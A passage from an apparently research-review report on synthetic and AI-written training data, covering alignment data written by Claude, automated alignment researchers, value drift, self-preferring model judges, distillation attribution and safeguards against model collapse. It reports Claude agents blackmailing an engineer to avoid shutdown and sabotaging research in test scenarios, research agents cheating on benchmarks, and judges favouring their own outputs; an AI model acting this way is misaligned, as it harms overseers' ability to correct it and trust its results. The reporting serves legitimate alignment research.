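Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The model that wrote the first drafts usually complied with harmful requests, so the method relied from the start on that model to correct its own harmful responses.

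A few principles are easier to read than the tens of thousands of human labels they replaced, but they leave more to the model's interpretation. Bai and colleagues warned that automating the labeling in this way could obscure how decisions are made, and they called their own choice of principles fairly ad hoc.

Other developers have adopted the idea. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. It also cites an attempt with the small Llama 3-8B model in which the synthetic data led to model collapse.

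### Dialogues, stories and documents

In earlier tests, Claude models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic tried to fix this with training data that Claude wrote. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

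| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | n/a | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only answers that avoid the harm | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

The researchers added instructions to Claude's prompt, such as to be honest and open about uncertainty, so that it would reason about values in its answers. They removed these instructions before training. The result from the advice data is the most impressive, because the model was trained on conversations in which the user faced a dilemma but tested on scenarios in which the AI faced one. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, so it had probably learned more than how to pass the test.

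Models also wrote documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

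Researchers elsewhere have used several models, or models and people together, to write the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents written by six models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions for the main tests. *Thomson* (2026) describes a process with more human input. Experts edited or rewrote some of the base model's answers to fit a written constitution, and three open models rewrote others under the same constitution. Preference training then favoured the revised answers.

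### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let models choose the training method as well as the data. Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten failures, such as sycophancy or deception. The agents trained open models with 2–7 billion parameters.

The rules forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Of the 1,601 methods they tried, 74% trained the target model on its own outputs, usually after selecting or relabelling them. For all ten failures, the top method improved the target's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

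The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

Another experiment came closer to a model training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, making more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet's data accounts for only part of the 65%.

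This work builds on an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). According to the research round-up *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026*, automated researchers closed 97% of the performance gap in a task of this kind.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a benchmark or automated audit for each failure, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 10–12 points in five of them, but the researchers' check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject drops of that size. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

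Claude models filled nearly every role in the main experiments. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and checked for cheating, and Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the behavioural audits. A blind spot shared by Claude models could therefore go unnoticed at every stage. Screening the data does not fully solve the problem, since Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

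### The argument for drift

Small shifts in a model's values could add up over many generations. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a value lies on a scale where 0 matches a human reference, and each model pushes its successor 0.01 further in the same direction. The difference between neighbouring generations would not look alarming, but after 50 generations the value would be 0.5 away from the human reference.

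Now suppose that each round of training also pulls the model 10% of the way back to the reference:

new slant = 0.9 × old slant + 0.01.

Once the slant reaches 0.1, the pull removes 0.01 per round, as much as the push adds. In general, the slant levels off at the push divided by the pull, so a pull of 5% would let it reach 0.2.

| Assumptions | Slant after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.01 | 0.50 |
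| Push of 0.01 in a random direction each time | About 0.07 in either direction |
| Constant push, 10% pull to a fixed reference | 0.10 |
| The same, but the reference also moves 2% of the way towards the model each round | 0.15, and still rising |

The last row could describe a developer who revises its principles with help from the current model, or a public whose views shift as people talk to chatbots. The model stays close to its reference, so checking it against the current reference would show little difference even though both had moved.

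Levelling off also does not guarantee a good outcome. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses what happens when a model's owner and the public repeatedly select its outputs. Depending on their preferences, the process can settle on a narrow consensus, a weak compromise or a refinement of what the owner wants.

Drift becomes serious only if the training data push each successive model in the same direction, the effect survives each round of training, and too little counteracts it. Researchers can test these conditions separately.

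### Self-preference in model judges

A model that judges training data could push it steadily in one direction by favouring its own kind of answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. Each model scored its own summaries higher than the other judges did. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

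When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it rose in line with their ability to recognise it. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each favoured whichever summary was labelled with its own name, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Reversing the order of the two summaries also changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

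A judge might choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for testing few models and for giving different judges different sets of competitors. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was known to be worse.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with that approach too. A model that gets a question wrong may be a poor judge of any answer to it, including its own. They compared how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer with how often it voted for another model's inferior answer to the same question. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

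Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained. GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries 18–23 points less often than other models' inferior ones. The remaining bias was strongest in some of the larger models, which are the most likely to serve as judges.

These results weaken the case for a strong, universal bias. Much of the apparent favouritism was uncertainty, and random errors add up far more slowly than a consistent bias. But the studies measured correctness and writing quality, so a judge could pass them and still consistently reward a particular moral outlook.

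### Correcting a flaw instead of copying it

The best evidence for a pull comes from the way Kutasov and colleagues made their advice data. Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose harmful actions they wanted to reduce, wrote the data. It drafted a user's dilemma, improved the draft and wrote an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part.

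Training on Sonnet 4's first answers reduced harmful actions only from 22% to 19%, while training on its rewritten answers reduced them to about 1%. Skipping the step that improved the dilemmas made little difference. A model can apparently recognise better conduct than it shows by default if it is given a clear standard.

The same study gives an example of a flaw that can pass through training data. The researchers got worse results when they filtered the answers with the preference model that normally supplied rewards than when they used a language model instructed to look for the harmful action. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated on how an agent should behave in these scenarios.

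In the drift model's terms, the rewrite is a far stronger pull than 10%, but it acts on a fault people had already found and could measure. There might be no pull at all on a value that nobody measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero yet misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, or that their tests cover every dangerous situation.

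### Values over many generations

When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the same model, most traits persisted or faded. Traits reliably grew in one set-up, which used direct preference optimisation with the latest model's answers labelled as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. When the weights carried over from round to round, traits such as superstitious optimism kept growing across a wide range of settings. Most of the text still scored well for coherence, although sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth almost disappeared.

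This set-up assumes that people always prefer the newest model's answers, so it constantly pushes training toward them. Roe and colleagues consider this assumption plausible for sycophancy, which users may keep rewarding. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another.

Growth was harder to reproduce under ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the later rounds of a run in which sycophancy had grown, this time with new random seeds, sycophancy grew again in only five of ten attempts. It grew in none when they also retrained the first model. The datasets were small, and each trait had only 12 test questions, so the results may not carry over to a large developer's training.

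A trait can also fade faster from a model's outputs than from its internals. In the ten-generation owl experiment, Vo and colleagues found that the last students kept about 58% of the first teachers' internal shift, although their mentions of owls had fallen much further. If the trend continued, about 45% of the shift would remain after 100 generations. However, the researchers did not try to remove the preference.

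Political opinions are closer to values. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) followed political tweets through chains of up to 20 small models and found that the share of neutral tweets rose. The models drifted away from strong statements, and a test for left-wing or right-wing bias could miss that change.

No published study seems to have tracked a value across successive commercial releases and shown that AI-written data changed it. The closest comparisons measure related behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared Qwen models with people in psychology experiments. Newer base models behaved more like people, but post-training made them less human-like, and the average effect size grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

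*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases with harmful prompts and found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%) but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models (down 7% and 5%). Developers also changed their data, training methods and safeguards between releases, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of AI-written alignment data.

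## Observations of released models and the open web

Researchers can also look for effects of synthetic data outside the laboratory, in the text and music that people post online and in the models that companies release. These observations cover real systems at full scale, but many things change at once, so most findings have more than one plausible explanation.

### How much of the web is AI-written

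*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, a public archive, from January 2021 to July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (generated by AI), and the researchers counted pages that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI writing or editing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold.

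Many archived pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the AI-written share was 35%. A developer who used only recent pages might get about a third AI-written pages before filtering. Using the whole snapshot would lower that to about 10%, because older pages dilute the newer ones, much as old data do in the accumulate scheme.

The share also varies by type of site.

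| Domain | First half of 2021 | First half of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Hardly anyone published AI text in 2021, so the figures for that year probably reflect false positives. The 2026 figure for .gov is about five pages out of 669, too few to show a trend.

Detector errors can push the total in either direction:

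flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90% of AI-written pages and flags 10% of all pages, the true AI-written share is about 10%, because false alarms and missed pages nearly cancel out. If it catches only 60%, the true share is about 15%. The same drop in the detection rate would raise the estimate for recent pages from 38% to 58%. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate from pages older than ChatGPT, but they have no equally simple way to count the AI-written pages that a detector misses.

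The Pew Research Center checked 62,370 pages with a second detector, which agreed with the first on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well the detectors agree, because most pages are human-written and two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, this implies that each flagged only about 63% of the pages the other did. The two totals were close, but the researchers had chosen the 0.2 threshold to bring them closer, and the same company made both detectors.

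Another weakness of the 35% figure is that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Still, Dolezal and colleagues (2026) used a different archive and found the same percentage for newly published websites.

The share is higher for new music on at least one streaming service. According to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, Deezer received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or 39% of uploads, and nearly 75,000 in April, or 44%. These figures imply roughly 95,000 other tracks a day in both months, so nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI. A music generator trained on a random sample of April's uploads would get nearly half of its data from other generators.

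### Models that name the wrong maker

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3, a new Chinese model, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Some took this as proof that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. Such confusion is still common. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer, most of them naming one of three companies.

| Developer named | Actual developers of the models |
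|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allen Institute for AI, Arcee, ByteDance, Morph, StepFun |
| DeepSeek | Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun, TNG |
| Anthropic | Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral, Prime Intellect |

Deliberate distillation is one possible cause. If a teacher's answers include "I am ChatGPT", a student trained on them may learn to give the same reply. *Just Ask* favours this kind of explanation, suggesting that data from the best-known developers dominates fine-tuning sets.

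Ordinary web text could have the same effect. People have posted many chatbot conversations since late 2022, so for a model that has learned to predict web text, "ChatGPT" may be the most likely answer to a question about its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) identifies general training data as the typical cause of a related error, in which a model presents links or documentation for a competitor's service as its own.

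A model may also share weights with the one named in its output. TNG is known for merging DeepSeek's models, so its model's answer may be partly correct about its origin.

The developer a model names can also depend on the prompt. Some models in *Just Ask* named different developers under different lines of questioning, which suggests that their answers don't reliably identify a single teacher. *STEMMA* (2026) tested prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves and found that some succeeded much more often than others. The models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

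Identity confusion, in which a model names another company as its developer, is weak evidence of distillation. Suppose that 60% of models distilled from GPT name OpenAI in some test, and 30% of other models do. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 25% chance that a model was distilled from GPT, seeing it name OpenAI should raise that estimate only to 40%. A correct answer is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can replace the teacher's name in the data before training.

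### Shared style and distinct habits

Models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

This similarity could arise because models train on one another's outputs, as it did in Vu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, or because they train on the same web pages or on the preferences of people with similar tastes. It is not possible to distinguish these causes from the outputs alone.

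Some of the models' habits are also becoming more common on the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes nearly doubled among recent pages between the first half of 2023 and 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Part of the rise may come from people picking up these habits from AI text, in which case even a model trained only on human writing would learn some of them.

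Despite these similarities, researchers can tell many models apart. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared the steps that ten coding agents took while fixing software. A classifier given only these steps correctly identified the agent behind a new attempt 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart.

One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was a Qwen model that its developers had trained on attempts by Claude 3.7. Oderinwale measured how far its behaviour differed from its teacher's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each action in two agents' behaviour and H is entropy, then

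divergence = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

The divergence is 0 if two agents use each action at the same rate and 1 if they have no actions in common. For example, if one agent spends half its steps reading and half editing, and another spends 80% reading and 20% editing, the divergence is about 0.07. The student and teacher had a divergence of 0.25, about half that of other pairs of agents. They also shared the same most distinctive two-step sequence, creating a file and then immediately running a test.

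This looks like an inherited habit, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. The student and teacher also ran in the same scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools, while some of the other agents used different ones. Oderinwale found that scaffolds leave strong marks of their own. Comparing only agents in the same scaffold would give a better estimate of what the student learned from its teacher.

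### Tracing a student to its teacher

Style can be a better clue to a model's teacher than the name it gives. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method called SCOUT that needs only text from the student and from a list of possible teachers:

1. All the models answer the same prompts.
2. A program replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "The old bridge collapsed" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, verb". It then counts sequences of three to five parts of speech.
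3. The average counts for each candidate teacher form its profile. The method drops the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. The program measures the distance between the student's answers and each profile, then adjusts it for how close the other candidates usually are to that profile.

The adjustment is

score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / usual spread of those distances.

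Suppose a student's distance from both A and B is 0.30. Other candidates are typically 0.32 from A and 0.45 from B, both with a spread of 0.05. The student's scores are therefore −0.4 for A and −3 for B. Many models write somewhat like A, so the student's resemblance to A means little, but its resemblance to B is unusual. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, and gives no verdict if the next-lowest score is too close.

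Jang and colleagues tested it on 12 public models descended from two Qwen models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained these descendants further, mostly with reinforcement learning or similar methods and without any new text from R1. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

| Method | Mathematics (two sets) | Conversation (two sets) |
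|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Earlier classifier based on parts of speech | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |
| Mistral model as judge | 12, 11 | 0, 1 |
| Comparison with the student before distillation | 12, 12 | 0, 4 |

SCOUT also correctly found no link to R1 in the two Qwen models from before distillation. The result is impressive, but the 12 descendants come from two closely related models, so they are not 12 independent tests. The result also shows that a teacher's style can persist through a good deal of later training. A disposition such as sycophancy may not, because developers have more reason to train it away than to change sentence structure.

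A match does not show how the developer obtained the text. A student model could have learned R1's style from R1 itself, from another of R1's students, or perhaps from R1 text that people posted online. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases, or models linked by distillation, may be too similar to tell apart. They also stress that the lack of a verdict does not clear a model, since it means only that the evidence favours no candidate.

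### Allegations of distillation between companies

The dispute over who trained on whose outputs has become diplomatic. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen.

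On 8 September, three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K3 and K2 |
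| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude models and GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies describe networks of accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. They also describe attempts to get around limits on showing a model's reasoning by prompting it to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. At the end of the month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a separate accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot.

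None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials rejected the US claims. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry, which told the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

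In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce also said that many US companies distil Chinese models. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, includes a note that the ministry denied the practice in China while describing it as widespread in both countries. The claim about US companies has some support. Nvidia lists Kimi K3 among its teacher models, and Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western developers use Chinese models to produce training data. However, using a model whose weights are public is different from evading a company's access controls.

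The strongest public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own disclosures. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write multilingual training data for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, but not that they ran secret campaigns of the size the agencies allege.

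Outsiders cannot check those larger claims without the American companies' access records. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Most of the teacher models listed for DeepSeek came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have influenced only later versions. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

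It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models' abilities. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason these models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Kyle Chan similarly argued in testimony to a US House committee that the campaigns were serious but that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

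Inheritance depends on which models supplied training data to which others. If the allegation about Kimi K3 is right, its reasoning data came partly from Claude, and Nvidia then used Kimi K3 to write reasoning data for its own models. The chain would run from Anthropic to Moonshot to Nvidia, and Nvidia may not have known about the first link. Since Moonshot would have had only Claude's text, the experiments on backdoors suggest that a hidden trigger would be unlikely to pass down the chain, but visible errors and habits of style could.

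One of the agencies' recommendations could make such chains less predictable. They advise American companies to secretly give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, for example with shallower reasoning. Any resulting flaws could spread to models whose developers had no part in the dispute, and wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Why better models do not settle the question

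Models have improved greatly while AI text has spread. In the records that Oderinwale analysed, Claude 3 Opus solved 11.7% of the software problems and Claude 4 solved 59.0%. This progress would be very hard to explain if the amount of AI text now on the web caused rapid collapse.

These gains could still obscure a smaller loss from AI text. Suppose better training methods raise a model's score by 12 points and AI text in its data lowers it by 2. The developer sees a rise of 10. To find the loss, someone would have to train a second model the same way on data without AI text, which would be expensive and would require a reliable way to remove that text. Developers also filter web pages before training, so the share of AI text on the web is a poor guide to the share in a model's data.

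Scores can also rise while variety falls. Oderinwale counted the different procedures in each agent's repertoire.

| Model | Problems solved | Procedures in repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 11.7% | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 | 23.9% | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 | 50.7% | 32 |
| Claude 4 | 59.0% | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0% | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 49 |

The newer Claude models solved far more problems than the older ones but used a smaller range of procedures, while GPT-4o used a larger range than GPT-4. The range may shrink simply because a model drops procedures that don't work. Nothing in these records connects the smaller range to synthetic data, but they show that a success rate alone would not reveal a loss of variety.

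Inherited traits are even harder for outsiders to trace. Blank and colleagues could link OLMo's sycophancy to its preference pairs only because OLMo's training data are public. With a closed model, they could have measured the same rise in sycophancy between two releases but could not have told whether it came from a teacher model, users' ratings or some other change.

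## Tests of safeguards for synthetic data

Checking answers can remove false ones but still leave a hidden trait in the data. Including a large share of real data can prevent model collapse without correcting the teacher model's mistakes. Developers therefore need several safeguards, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, on small models.

### Verification

If a teacher model is wrong with probability p, and a verifier passes a share φ of its right answers and ψ of its wrong ones, then

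wrong share of the kept data = pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ).

Suppose a teacher model generates 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a verifier passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The verifier keeps 9,025 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 1.1% of the kept data are wrong. If the verifier instead makes the same mistakes as the teacher and passes all 500 wrong answers, 5.2% of the kept data are wrong. This is slightly worse than the 5% with no verifier, because the verifier still rejects some right answers.

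Rejecting correct answers can also do harm. This verifier rejects 475 of them, which matters little if they are spread evenly across subjects. But if 500 of the correct answers were about rare subjects and all the rejections fell on those, 95% of the correct answers on rare subjects would be lost. The overall pass rate would be the same in both cases, so developers should measure the pass rate separately for each subject.

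Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good a verifier has to be in a simple case. The student is a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes, and it has unlimited generated labels. There is a breakdown point,

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If the teacher's error rate is below the breakdown point p*, the student matches the best possible classifier. Above p*, the student learns the exact opposite of the right labels, because wrong labels outnumber right ones in the kept data. In the example, p* is 50% without a verifier and 83% with the first verifier.

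This threshold is surprisingly generous, but it relies on a huge number of labels affecting the same few weights, so that the majority outweighs the rest. Facts often appear too rarely for this to work. If only one sentence in the data mentions an obscure battle and it gives the wrong year, the data contains nothing to correct the error.

Feng and colleagues also tested a model on predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task for which a program can compute the right answers. After training on 200,000 examples, the model came within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

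New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than this teacher, despite having 50 times as much data. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the new models' accuracy. A verifier that passed every right answer and about half of the wrong ones was roughly good enough for the new models to beat the teacher.

In a second test, on news summaries, a stronger model was not a better verifier. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large set of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They used different methods to select some of its summaries and trained new copies of Llama-2 on the selected summaries.

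- Selecting the eighth that overlapped most with the human summaries produced a better student than training on all the human summaries.
- Letting Llama-2 select the summaries it found most predictable produced a student better than the teacher.
- Letting Llama-3 select worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself.

The first method needs the human summaries, which developers who rely on synthetic data usually lack. The success of self-selection is encouraging, but it was partly due to articles that the teacher had never trained on, and the test covered only one round. Keeping the most predictable text in every round is likely to reduce variety.

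Even an outside verifier may stop helping after many rounds of training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Yi and colleagues that the early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. Self-training with faulty verifiers has shown similar reversals.

### How much real data to mix in

The theory gives conditions under which real data keep training stable, but it doesn't give a percentage of real data that works in every case. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* looked for good percentages by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, each on a different mixture of web pages and one kind of synthetic text.

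| Synthetic text | Share that gave the lowest error |
|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten in clear prose | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% in larger ones |
| New textbook-style text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web pages reached the same error 5–10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the originals. Rewrites by a model with 70 billion weights were no better for training than those by one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse.

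The 30% figure is approximate because the researchers tested shares of 20% and 50% in their finest search, but nothing in between, and used 33% in their main experiments. The web pages were also unfiltered, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad text. A developer that already filters its pages carefully might gain less. The researchers measured average error after one round, and this error could fall even while rare knowledge disappears.

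Mixing in real data can have side effects over several rounds of training. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its answers, for five rounds. They adjusted the first model so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, then compared the two for each version on 600 multiple-choice questions.

| Training in each round | Final accuracy | Final confidence minus accuracy |
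|---|---|---|
| Own answers, two passes | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| Own answers, one pass | 56.9% | −1.7 points |
| Half own answers, half reference answers | 56.9% | −19.0 points |

Accuracy started at 57.3%, so an accuracy test would have shown almost nothing wrong with any of these models. But under standard self-training, accuracy on the fifth of answers the model was most confident about fell from 87% to 80%. Replacing half of the answers with reference answers made the model's confidence far too low. Rescaling the model's probabilities afterwards easily corrected most of this, without any labelled answers.

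The overconfidence was avoidable too. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Random errors remain, but nothing pushes the model steadily towards greater confidence. Standard self-training broke this balance by using each answer twice and by never sampling the least likely words. When the researchers removed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed flat for the four rounds they tracked, though they ran this version only once.

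### Training less on predictable words

In *ForTIFAI* (2025; a version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. A fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to text it wrote than to unfamiliar text, so high confidence is a rough sign that a passage is synthetic. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token the model already gives a probability above 0.9 and trains on the rest as usual.

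The researchers tested it with Llama and Gemma models of about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the newest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added one batch of new human text. By the last stage, about a sixth of the data was human-written. To measure how well the model retained facts, they checked whether it gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

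The study's best-known result is that models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data. This figure comes from testing the Llama model on facts from the first batch, which a model rewrote at every stage. With the study's method, the score took about 2.3 times as many stages to fall below 75%. The study's conclusion gives a factor of 1.7. By either figure, the method delays the decline but does not stop it.

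The differences in benchmark scores were modest. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model's final overall fact score was 71.4%, compared with 69.2% under ordinary training. Its score on a common-sense test was 2.7 points higher, but the gap was already 3.3 points before any synthetic data was added. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, the same objective kept confidence within two points of accuracy.

The method is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a simulation with bell curves, ignoring the most probable 15% of the scale slowed the loss of variance, but a slightly lower threshold could make the variance grow without limit. Because the method uses only the model's confidence, it skips well-known true statements along with the model's own clichés.

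### Filtering samples and forecasting losses

Another idea is to choose samples that pull each new model back towards the original. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, describe the error in a model's parameters as a random walk:

new error = reduced old error + new noise.

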